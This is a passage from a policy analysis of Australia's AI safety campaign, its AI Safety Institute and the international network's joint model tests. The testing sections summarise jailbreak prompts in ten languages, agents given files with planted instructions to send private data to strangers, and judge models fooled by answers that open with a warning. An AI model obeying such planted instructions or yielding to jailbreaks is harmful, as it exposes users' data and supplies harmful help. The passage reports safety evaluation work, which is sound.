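The campaign also asked parties and candidates where they stood on the two requests. It published the answers on 30 April in Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing populist party, fully supported both, as did Pocock and some other independents. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes".

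Labor and the Coalition, the two sides that could form a government, were less forthcoming. The Coalition criticised Labor for holding roundtables and commissioning reports instead of acting, but did not say whether it wanted an institute or an Act. The campaign marked Labor's logo with only a question mark and quoted no answer from the party. Labor then won a clear majority in the lower house, so the independents never got the bargaining power the campaign had hoped for.

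On 14 May, Ayres's first day as industry minister, the campaign sent the letter to him and Charlton. The accompanying release, also in Journal of Cyber Policy, linked both requests to the treasurer's plans for AI and productivity. Alongside the release, Good Ancestors published a white paper proposing that Australia host the next AI summit.

| Date | Document | Main requests | Summit text cited |
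|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Open letter to Husic | Recognition of catastrophic risks; support for safety research | None, because no summit had taken place |
| August 2024 | Campaign's release on the Senate hearing | An institute | Seoul Declaration |
| November 2024 | Pocock's additional comments | A national AI safety centre; guardrails legislation | None |
| 24 March 2025 | Open letter and release | An institute; an AI Act | Seoul Declaration |
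| 8 April 2025 | Sadler's article in The Strategist | An institute, with an AI Act as a further option | Seoul Declaration |
| 30 April 2025 | Election scorecard release | Party support for an institute and an AI Act | None by name, though it said that Australia had "committed" |
| 14 May 2025 | Release on the letter to the new ministers | An institute; an AI Act | The Seoul summit, as a promise by Husic |

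The campaign did not quote the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement or the Paris Statement in any of these releases. This was a missed opportunity for the AI Act in particular, which the Ministerial Statement supports better than the Declaration does. But the Ministerial Statement needs a lot of explanation, while the phrase "create or expand AI safety institutes" fits easily into a press release and seems to need none.

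### A broken promise

This argument holds only if Australia promised an institute and failed to deliver it, and if that failure damages its standing with other governments. Australia had no institute in early 2025, but the wording of the Declaration makes it doubtful that it had promised one.

The advocates said least about how falling short of the commitments would harm Australia. Sadler gave no example of a partner government complaining. The other founders of the Network had accepted Australia without an institute, which suggests they were not too worried. Officials in London or Seoul also seem very unlikely to trust Australia less on trade or defence because it had been slow to set up a small technical body.

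The argument was more effective in domestic politics than its premises justified. A minister would have needed a paragraph to rebut the one-sentence accusation, by explaining that Australia had only "supported" the efforts of others. That explanation is accurate but sounds like an excuse.

The Seoul commitment's other weakness is that almost any institute would satisfy it. A government could hire five people, call them an AI safety institute and claim to have kept its promise. When ministers announced the institute in November 2025, Australians for AI Safety immediately had to turn to its leadership, mission and funding. The campaign pointed out that the British institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but nothing in the Seoul Declaration would have helped it ask for a similar budget.

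### What the allies have

Advocates had been comparing Australia with other countries since 2023, so this argument did not depend on the summits. The facts mostly supported the comparison, and anyone could check them. Senators could also ask what a foreign institute cost, as Pocock did. The comparison also appealed to journalists. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, which reported the November 2025 announcement, opened with a list of the governments Australia was following.

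A list of countries does not show that Australia should copy them, because their reasons may not apply to Australia. The United States and Britain have leading AI developers, and their institutes can work closely with those companies. Canada and Singapore are better comparisons because, like Australia, they depend heavily on models built elsewhere. A sceptical finance minister might still ask why Australia should not just read the test results its allies produce.

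The argument became harder to make in 2025, as the US government moved towards deregulation. Sadler answered that this made an Australian institute more necessary, because American developers would be less likely to deal with the risks at source. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If Australia needs an institute both when its allies are active and when its most important ally is losing interest, then their behaviour does not really decide the matter. Sadler would have done better to base the case on the risks themselves.

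### A seat at the table

The version of this argument that the campaign quoted most often was Ord's warning that Australia might have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future". The argument depends on the assumption that a country without an institute has less influence and would gain more by founding one.

Australia was a founding member of the Network and had helped to steer the Paris summit, so the claim that it lacked a seat was wrong if taken literally. A more defensible version concerns what Australia could contribute as a participant. Officials whose own staff test models can question other governments' findings and offer results in exchange. The experts' joint submission of 2024 made the argument this way, referring to both learning and contributing.

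Sadler added that an institute would make Australia less reliant on others for technical knowledge, and that governments had used such reliance as a bargaining chip in other areas of security. This is probably the advocates' best argument for a defence audience, because it holds even if Australia never promised anything and its allies are friendly today.

An institute would reduce this dependence but not end it, because its staff would still need access to models that foreign companies control. Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland researcher who supported the campaign, acknowledged in November 2025 that the institute's leaders would have to negotiate with AI companies for access and would need credibility in Silicon Valley. The campaign's releases gave no example of a smaller country's institute changing what a leading developer did. Australia might therefore gain better information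 but little influence over developers.

### Less risk than a law

Sadler's article treated an institute as the easier of the campaign's two requests. He assumed that American technology companies and the US government would resist an AI Act but tolerate an institute, and that an institute could do enough good to be worth having without the Act.

The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. American companies had objected to Australia's plans for a law, whereas Microsoft had supported an institute before the Senate. By November 2025, according to the campaign, the Business Council of Australia and the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia also supported an institute, though the two agree on little technology policy. That month, Chaney (2025) called an institute a "no-regret" first step and stressed that it would not be a regulator.

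The second assumption is weaker, because without a law the government may be unable to act on what an institute finds. Companies accept the institute because it is harmless to them.

The argument also damaged the campaign's other request, an AI Act. Sadler said that an Act had merit, and the campaign always asked for both an Act and an institute. But by arguing that an institute carried no political risk and an Act carried a lot, he gave a cautious minister good reason to found the institute and leave the Act for later.

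### Trust, the argument without a summit

The campaign's other regular argument was that Australians would not use AI they did not trust, so the government needed to make it safe if it wanted the economic benefits. Sadler made the point after the Senate hearing in 2024, and the campaign gave it much more space in the May 2025 letter to the new ministers. The letter cited a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which a third of Australians trusted AI systems and more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation. It also compared AI with aviation, which grew because strict safety rules gave people the confidence to fly.

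The argument that an institute would increase trust in AI, and therefore adoption, suited ministers who wanted to talk about productivity, but the evidence for it is weaker than the surveys suggest. In a University of Queensland poll that the campaign quoted, 90% of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute, but people are not very good at predicting how a new government body would affect them. Ayres noted that Australians were apprehensive about AI but also "big adopters" of it. If they use it heavily without trusting it, distrust may not be holding back adoption as much as the campaign supposed.

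### What the government replied

No minister or official seems to have publicly and directly answered the claim about a broken Seoul promise before November 2025. The closest thing to a reply was the statement that Australia was already taking part in international work. Shortly after the Seoul summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described a key outcome as a commitment to deeper cooperation and dialogue between nations. In *Private Members' Bill*, the Labor MP Alison Byrnes told Parliament that Australia was collaborating on the science of AI safety through the Network. She probably spoke before December 2025, because she used the name that the Network dropped that month. Neither statement addressed whether Australia was obliged to set up an institute.

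Senate Estimates hearings, where senators question officials several times a year about their departments' work and spending, would have been the obvious place to get an answer. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's summaries suggest that senators seldom asked. Its *Key issues* covers the June 2024 hearings, which began two weeks after Seoul, and the only AI topic it lists for the industry portfolio is the use of AI in the resources sector. The committee's *Additional Estimates 2024-25* (2025) lists no AI topic for the industry department in February 2025, a month before the open letter.

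Senators asked about AI guardrails on 10 October 2025, but the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) does not mention an institute. Senators asked about the institute's structure and governance on 4 December, nine days after the government announced it, according to the committee's summary for that day.

These lists give only topics, so they may leave out a short exchange, and officials can also reply to senators in writing. Even so, they help to explain why the campaign's version of Seoul went unchallenged for so long. A department has to respond to a senator's question but not to a press release, and the crossbenchers who supported an institute apparently did not use Estimates to ask officials what they thought Australia had agreed to.

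In a November 2025 briefing to the minister, later released under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) wrote that announcing the institute would reaffirm Australia's "commitment to collaborate with international partners on AI safety". Unlike the campaign, the department drew on all three summits, attributing this commitment to the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Paris Statement. The released passage does not describe the institute as something Australia had promised.

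### How far the "pledge" travelled

Early coverage of the Seoul summit mentioned a promised institute less prominently, if at all. HR Career's *Seoul tech safety backed* (2024), for example, presented the agreements as a step towards international cooperation on AI safety research and governance.

By November 2025 the campaign's version had reached the press. Just before the official announcement, InnovationAus' *Australia to Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that ministers were "making good on a pledge" from the previous year. The technology news site also repeated the mistaken claim that Australia was the only Seoul signatory without an institute, and mentioned the experts who had called for action. Another news outlet, The Point (2025), repeated the story, including the word "pledge". InnovationAus knew about the announcement in advance, so it may have got the idea of a pledge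 from the government, but the "only signatory" claim almost certainly began with the campaign.

Lawyers were more careful. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) noted that Australia was following other Seoul signatories. It said they had committed to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance, but did not say they had pledged to create institutes. The UTS Human Technology Institute also read the commitment in this narrower way.

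At the press conference on 25 November, ministers went well beyond the department's briefing. Charlton said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" and was now delivering, and Ayres agreed that Australia had signed up to this in May 2024 (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). The campaign had been saying almost exactly this since March.

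The ministers' remarks are the best support the campaign's reading ever received, but they are poor evidence of what happened in Seoul. Neither man was in charge of AI policy at the time. Once they had decided to found an institute, both also had an obvious reason to accept a claim that had embarrassed the government for months, because doing so let them present a new and rather late decision as a promise kept.

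The government was more cautious in writing. Ayres and Charlton (2025) said in their joint release of the same day, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, that the institute would work with the Network and help Australians use AI with confidence, but they did not mention Seoul. When the Australian Government finally replied to Pocock's recommendation in April 2026, it pointed to the new institute and to Australia's role as a founding member of the Network, without claiming to be fulfilling a Seoul pledge. Officials usually check written statements more closely than a minister's remarks to reporters, which may be why the promise appeared only in the remarks.

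## What did membership of the international network give Australia?

Australia became a founding member of the Network in November 2024, a year before its government announced an AI safety institute. Membership gave a few Australian researchers interesting work and useful foreign contacts. It also gave campaigners an argument, though officials could cite membership in reply.

### How a country without an institute got in

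According to CSIS, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit. Its members first met six months later in San Francisco, where they issued a mission statement describing themselves as the "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" of nine countries and the European Commission (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Australia's member was its industry department, which qualified as a government mandated office. The department was responsible for AI, but the members also called themselves "technical organisations", a term that only loosely fits a policy department.

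No rule prevented Australia from joining. Shortly before the Network's launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. They proposed tiers of membership. Countries with an institute or an equivalent national body would vote and see everything the members shared, while countries whose efforts were still "nascent" would be associates, with a place in working groups but no vote. Australia would probably have been an associate under this plan. The founding documents contain no such tiers, and the only distinction they make between members is that the American institute would be the first chair.

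Australia also contributed research funding. The US standards agency NIST, which housed the American institute, listed the contributions in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. CSIRO was investing A$2.2 million (US$1.42 million) a year in research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. South Korea, by comparison, pledged US$1.8 million a year for four years. NIST did not make clear whether the Australian money was new, so it may have paid for work that CSIRO was doing anyway.

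### An argument for both sides

Membership made Australia's lack of an AI safety institute more obvious to advocates, because the country now belonged to a network named after such institutes. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, that Australia should take advantage of the "burgeoning network of AI Safety Institutes". The gap was also visible in the bylines of the Network's test reports. Canada and Singapore signed their chapters "Canada AISI" and "Singapore AISI", while the Australian chapters carry only the country's name, in one case with a credit to CSIRO's data science arm, Data61.

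Membership let the government answer calls for an institute by saying, as Alison Byrnes in effect did in Parliament, that Australia was already taking part. A minister could then reasonably ask what an institute would add. This answer would not have worked under the membership tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed, because associate status would have been a constant embarrassment. By admitting Australia as a full member, the other governments gave up perhaps their best means of pressing it to build an institute.

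### Testing models in ten languages

The Network's members completed their first joint test, a pilot, in time for the San Francisco meeting. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. According to NIST, small differences in method could affect the results, which is a problem for governments that want to rely on one another's findings.

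Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in which members tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The three countries reported on it on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit, in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

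Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise. Some were requests for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, invasions of privacy or breaches of intellectual property. Others were attempts at "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to get a model to ignore its instructions. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language then checked the ratings.

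On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10–15%, but both models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages, which surprised the testers. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. The judging model's ratings differed from people's in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

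Australia did the Mandarin testing, with technical help from Data61. The Australians checked the judge's verdicts and independently reran the Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Japan was the only other member to rerun the tests in its own language. In Mandarin, only about two-thirds of the answers to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable, and several kinds of attack succeeded more than half the time. In one case, both models' answers opposed taking revenge on drug buyers who had not paid but did not mention that selling drugs was illegal.

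The headline figures come from a single run in each language, and in most languages few people checked the answers. Vij and colleagues considered the lessons about method more important than the scores.

### Testing agents

The Network's third exercise dealt with AI agents, which are models that can plan a task and use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry it out. Members published the exercise when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity.

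For the first strand, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the same as before, except that Hindi was added and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. The tools were simulated, so no real money was at risk. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained planted instructions to send private data to a stranger. A few were innocent but careless, such as a request to post some tweets, one of which contained a password.

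The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The best result in any language, about 57%, was far below the scores in the earlier exercise, though the models and tasks were different. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused or bungled a harmless request. But an agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. Canada's team found that agents sometimes resisted planted instructions in Farsi only because they were bad at following instructions in that language, and expected them to become less safe as they improved.

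Australia again did the Mandarin part. It also joined Japan and South Korea in checking Singapore's English verdicts, and proposed extra measures with France. When users openly asked for help with fraud, the larger agent passed 38% of the tasks in Mandarin and 56% in English. The Australians were particularly doubtful about using models as judges. On leaks of information, one model's verdicts differed from people's in 65% of Mandarin cases and 34% of English ones. That model's highest overall disagreement rate in any language was 41%, so the Australians probably also counted disagreements about the type of pass or failure.

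The cybersecurity strand was Australia's most substantial technical contribution. Only Australia, the British institute and the EU's AI Office ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. The testers gave two downloadable models hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. The easier collection had 79 puzzles and the harder one had 40 at professional level. Each model normally had ten attempts at each puzzle.

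In one comparison, the two models succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts at the easier puzzles, but only 10.5% and 8.2% of attempts at the harder ones. The testers mainly wanted to know how much such scores depend on how the test is run. Doubling the amount of text a model could process in an attempt made almost no difference, nor did removing one of its tools. One model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output, but it is unclear which, because Seah and colleagues name one model in their results and the other in their recommendations.

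Faults in the tests were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle listed a file to open as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A government that relied on scores like these without reading the transcripts could easily conclude that a model was less capable than it was.

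In its account of the Vancouver meeting, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources credited four local contributors to the agent tests:

- CSIRO's Data61
- Gradient Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Sydney
- Mileva Security Labs
- UNSW's AI Institute

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources later added a fifth group, the startup Harmony Intelligence, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). It gives the same five names for the language test in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), but that report's Mandarin chapter credits only Data61, so it is hard to tell how much each group did.

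These exercises taught Australians how to test models, but there is no sign that they gave Australia access to frontier models before release. Members tested models that were already available, and by the end of 2026 those models were far behind the frontier. The lessons about translation, judging and faulty tests remain more useful than the scores.

### The research agenda with Canada

Australia and Canada jointly led work on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, which members also published for the Vancouver meeting. It covers harms such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images of people who have not consented. Its main technical subject is how to show where content came from, for example with a watermark or a record of its history attached to the file. No single technique does this reliably, and even the strongest watermarks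 can fail when attacked.

The members set out four priorities in a research agenda. They wanted better safeguards inside the models that generate content, and better ways to evaluate watermarks and similar techniques. They also asked researchers to study how synthetic content spreads and affects public trust, and to develop newer methods, such as text watermarks that survive translation. The agenda is not binding, and each member decides its own priorities.

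Ed Husic had named AI-generated disinformation as his bigger concern at Bletchley, so this subject suited the Australian government better than loss of control would have, but it was further from what the advocates worried about most. Australia led the Network's work on a real problem, but that did not show that the government had accepted the campaign's view of catastrophic risk.

### Did researchers gain more than campaigners?

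Researchers gained more in practical terms. Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* lists three testing exercises with the Network. As part of Australia's contribution to international safety work, the industry department also paid Gradient to write a method for analysing the risks of several AI agents working together. Staff at the British institute reviewed the drafts, and the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 refers to the method. The department's money and the joint tests are fairly solid benefits, although charities write impact reports partly for their funders, and Gradient might have met the British researchers anyway.

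The campaigners' gains were less definite. The Network made it easier for them to compare Australia with other countries, but it did not give them a formal role.

The two groups were not entirely separate. Harmony Intelligence was the company of Soroush Pour, one of the campaign's Senate witnesses. Gradient Institute had also been asking for an institute since July 2023, and wrote a paper on the subject with Good Ancestors. Because they had helped with the tests, they could tell officials from experience what an institute's staff would do. They could also point out that the department had needed to get most of its technical expertise from outside, though a sceptic might answer that this had worked quite well.

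### The Network drops "safety"

In early December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change as part of a trend, since the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Australia had announced its AI Safety Institute about two weeks earlier.

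The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reason for the network's new name. Members wanted to concentrate on the science of measuring AI so that this science could keep pace with the technology. The government presented this as a way to increase trust and adoption, and did not say what was wrong with the old name.

The Network's first product under its new name was a list of eight points that members agreed on, published in February 2026 as the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The points are sensible and rather general. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and estimate uncertainty. They also agreed that evaluators should check for faults,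 for example by reading transcripts, and consider different languages and cultures. These last two points are close to the lessons of the joint tests, so Australia's work probably had a small influence on them.

Members left five questions open, including which tests should come first when money is short and how much information evaluators should share. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed a longer guide for outside evaluators, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide explains how to choose tests, compare results and bring out a model's full ability. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the open questions. Australia did not, though its institute had been fully operational for only a few months.

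### A retreat, or a way to keep the Americans?

Some of the Network's output supports the view that it retreated from safety. At its launch in 2024, members agreed on a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. In February 2026 they listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models" (explicit accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to harm). Without one, an evaluation may show that a model is good at chemistry but not whether that makes it dangerous. The 2026 documents are about how to test well, with much less on which dangers to look for.

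The change is smaller than it looks, however, because in many ways the new name described what the Network was already doing. Building common testing practices was already one of the four priorities in the mission statement, along with research, shared guidance and including other countries. The members had put method ahead of results in both of the larger joint tests. Canada's 2026 paper deals with what to withhold when a test concerns biological or chemical weapons, and the members planned to work on AI agents next.

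The other explanation is that the members changed the name to keep the United States in the network. The personal blog hey.paris says this was "presumably" the reason and calls American membership nominal. This is a guess, but some evidence supports it. The United States was not among the participants in the language or agent tests, and it was the only member that did not support the agenda on synthetic content. But it had not left the network. It sent someone to Vancouver, and the cybersecurity testers used American code for the harder set of puzzles.

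American involvement then increased. The US government's centre for AI standards hosted the San Diego meeting, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST said the centre took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The announcement did not use the word "safety". The guide the members completed in July 2026 builds mainly on a NIST document.

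The wish to keep the United States involved explains the timing of the name change better than a general loss of interest in safety does, although no government has given that as its reason and Britain had its own reasons to prefer the new name. Accepting the change was probably reasonable for Australia, which depends heavily on American models and gains little from a network without the US government. The new name is less useful to campaigners, because belonging to a network for "measurement, evaluation and science" does not so obviously require a country to have a safety institute.

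By then Australia had an institute, which signed an agreement with its British counterpart in May 2026. According to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, including in cyber attacks, and may exchange staff. Adan and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that governments might share their most sensitive testing methods only with countries they already trusted with intelligence. Britain and Australia are old intelligence partners, so they might have cooperated on AI anyway. But this agreement is between two institutes, and Australia could hardly have signed it in that form a year earlier. It is better evidence than anything in the Network's own record for the campaign's claim that an institute would bring more than membership alone.

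## Did the commitments open doors in Canberra?

From August 2024 advocates had an argument based on the Seoul Declaration. By late 2025 Good Ancestors, the charity whose chief executive coordinates the Australians for AI Safety campaign, had a fair amount of access to government, mostly through the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister. Access here means that a minister's adviser answers emails, officials read a draft before they decide, or someone has a seat on a committee. There is little sign that Good Ancestors gained this access by quoting the summits.

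### The formal channels

| Channel | Who could take part | Place of safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on safe and responsible AI, 2023 | Anyone | Good Ancestors made a submission and helped others to write theirs |
| Senate select committee, 2024 | Anyone in writing; invited witnesses in person | Greg Sadler and Soroush Pour gave evidence |
| Senate Estimates | Senators and officials | None, so they depended on senators to ask questions |
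| AI Expert Group, February to June 2024 | Twelve government appointees | The head of Gradient Institute |
| Permanent AI advisory body | Twelve nominees from 275 applicants | None, because the government cancelled it |
| Copyright and AI Reference Group | Member organisations | Good Ancestors, by May 2026 |
| Ministers' offices | Anyone the office chose to see | Good Ancestors, from July 2025 at the latest |

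The public channels were useful for putting ideas on record, and the Senate hearing led Pocock to recommend a safety centre. But people who make submissions have no right to a reply, and even the Senate committee waited a long time for one.

The AI Expert Group was closer to the decisions, as the government had asked it to advise on testing, transparency and accountability for AI in legitimate but high-risk settings. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New expert group will help guide future safe and responsible AI Australia* (2024), the group first met on 2 February 2024 and had until 30 June to finish. It came from the government's response to the 2023 consultation, which began before the Bletchley summit.

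Lawyers and academics held most of the seats on the expert group, judging by the list in Information Age's *Govt appoints AI expert group*. Bill Simpson-Young was the member closest to the campaign. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduced him as co-founder and chief executive of Gradient Institute, which also wanted a national safety institute. Another member, Bronwyn Fox of CSIRO, sat on the panel for the International AI Safety Report as a result of Bletchley, but as a chief scientist she would probably have had a seat on the expert group anyway.

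The government planned to follow the group with a permanent advisory body drawn from civil society, industry and academia. The 2024–25 budget set aside A$21.6 million for this body and the National AI Centre combined, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). That budget came out shortly before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have prompted the plan. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Ministerial Submissions from DISR Science and Technology Group* lists two briefings to Ed Husic in June 2024 on how to select the members, the later one with an amended timetable.

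Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it* (2026) drew on documents that the government released under a Senate order. It reported that Husic had written to twelve nominees by February 2025, and that they then heard nothing for six months. In August an adviser to Tim Ayres, the new minister, agreed that officials could tell the nominees, but not the hundreds of other applicants, that the body would not go ahead. If nominees asked why, officials were to mention the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". The selection had cost A$188,337.

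It is not clear how much the campaign lost, because it might not have gained a seat and the opposition saw the body mainly as a place for companies. The opposition's industry spokesman, Hawke (2025), complained in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* that the decision had left businesses "voiceless". The government said it would rely instead on existing mechanisms, targeted consultations and the new AI Safety Institute, which has no standing panel of outside experts, according to Startup Daily. The government had agreed to the institute that advocates wanted but dropped a body on which some of them might have sat.

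This made advocates more dependent on ministers' goodwill, because ministers choose whom to include in a targeted consultation. Members of an advisory body can expect a hearing even when their advice is unwelcome. Pocock told Ayres at Senate Estimates that the government was "basically giving us industry lines" and should listen more to independent researchers and civil society.

### Good Ancestors and Charlton's office

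The best evidence on informal access is the correspondence between Good Ancestors and Charlton's office, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released in August 2026 under freedom of information law. The emails run from July 2025 to June 2026, and officials blacked out most names and some passages.

The charity met the office on 23 July 2025. Charlton seems to have taken part, because the charity answered "the Minister's provocation" in its follow-up email. He had apparently asked what Australia could do apart from regulating, and whether it had any power to shape AI. The charity replied that Australia could invent "the airbags and crumple zones of AI" and already had influence over the safety of cars, drugs and aircraft. It also sketched an AI Act that would require developers to follow best-practice standards, which ministers or regulators could update without a new law,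 as they do in aviation.

In August the charity sent the office a "stress test" of Australian law, in which about 60 experts considered whether existing regulators could handle various AI threats. The experts thought regulators could do more in their own fields, but that some serious risks from general-purpose AI were no regulator's responsibility. Nearly three-quarters thought it likely that AI agents would cause 9 to 40 deaths a year in Australia, or A$20 million to A$200 million in damage. The charity assembled this group, so the estimates are fairly weak evidence about the risk. But the government and the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, had been calling for an analysis of gaps in the law, and the charity was offering one free.

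Charlton's office put the charity in touch with the department, which discussed the report with the charity after at least one reminder. The charity was not fully satisfied with officials' understanding. In October, it noted that a Treasury review of AI and consumer law had used a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture as its example of risk.

On 5 November Good Ancestors and CivAI, an American group that demonstrates what AI can do, held a breakfast at Parliament House on how people could misuse AI. Charlton attended. According to Good Ancestors, he said he was keen to hear more from it and from Global Shield, which works on catastrophic risks, while the government prepared its National AI Plan. An adviser met Good Ancestors at Parliament House on 20 November. That afternoon the charity sent the adviser a proposal for an institute, written with Gradient about a year earlier, and a paper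 on synthetic DNA. By six o'clock the adviser had asked the department about the DNA idea.

On the morning of 24 November the office asked for a chat, and less than three hours later the charity supplied a quote praising an Australian institute. Ministers had almost certainly made their decision by then, since a briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the announcement date as 25 November. The office wanted an endorsement rather than advice, although it is unlikely to have asked a group it expected to be difficult.

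The charity's next contribution was more practical than another open letter. In December it sent early results from a survey of almost 150 people with experience in AI safety, including staff of leading companies and foreign institutes, on what would persuade them to work for the Australian institute. The charity also pointed out that such people do not browse public service job advertisements. This information would help a department trying to hire researchers quickly.

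None of these emails appears to mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. The charity referred to other countries mostly for ideas. It argued that existing institutes had left gaps that Australia could fill, and that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained sensible safety measures despite its deregulatory headlines.

The summits may still have helped. Accountability politics works mainly in public, and it would be tactless to accuse an adviser's government of breaking a promise while asking for a meeting. The campaign had sent Charlton its open letter, along with the claim about Seoul, ten weeks before the July meeting, which may have helped secure it. The charity may also have used the Seoul argument in its proposal for an institute, since it drafted the proposal only a few months after the summit. But the contact seems to have continued because the charity kept producing things the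 office could use, which any well-informed group could have done without a declaration to quote.

### Synthetic DNA

Good Ancestors' work on synthetic DNA is a better test of whether access brought influence, because the charity wanted one specific rule. Laboratories can order custom DNA by post, and a malicious customer could use it to build a pathogen. In 2024 the charity asked the Senate inquiry for compulsory screening of these orders. In November 2025 it told Charlton's office that announcing the screening requirement in the National AI Plan would be "very achievable and free".

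The plan, published on 2 December, said only that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. The charity was pleased to see the subject included, but it had known about the group before the plan came out, so the government had mostly described work already under way. The adviser's quick inquiry had not produced a rule, and more than five months later the charity was publicly asking for one.

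It coordinated an open letter to Julie Collins, the agriculture minister, dated 4 May 2026 and now among the emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. More than 125 people signed, including Toby Ord, Soroush Pour and the independent MP Kate Chaney. Their argument has three steps:

- Making a biological weapon used to require rare expertise, but AI systems can now supply much of it. The letter cites a study in which a model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses.
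- Safeguards in the AI systems are not enough. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any, and users can often get around them.
- An attacker still needs the physical material, so the government should control that. Australia's Director of Biosecurity can already attach conditions to import permits without new legislation.

The signatories asked Collins to require importers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and check suspicious customers. They also asked for background checks to focus on people importing higher-risk material, and for a review of the whole system involving the AI Safety Institute. The cost should be low because the main suppliers already screen voluntarily. The letter is less convincing on DNA made inside Australia, including with benchtop machines, which an import condition would not cover and the signatories left to the review.

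The campaign's signatories cited the International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit, as evidence that AI can help with weapons. They did not cite the Bletchley or Seoul summits themselves. Good Ancestors had contributed to the report's 2026 edition and offered to brief every MP and senator on it. This scientific report was more useful to the campaign than anything governments had signed at the summits.

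The signatories also compared Australia with its partners, more carefully than the campaign had in 2025. They said the United States, New Zealand, the EU and Britain were "each taking steps" on screening. Their notes cite a White House action, a New Zealand bill, a European proposal and British guidance. These sources fit that wording but do not show that any of the four had a complete compulsory system.

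The letter does cite the government's own commitments, but they come from domestic policy rather than the summits. The National AI Plan makes regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields, and the signatories called on Collins's department to act on that responsibility. They also cited Australia's official aim of keeping biosecurity risks very low. The tactic is the same as in the Seoul argument, but the case is stronger because the plan was recent, the government had written it alone, and the responsible department already had the power to act.

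### A seat on the copyright group

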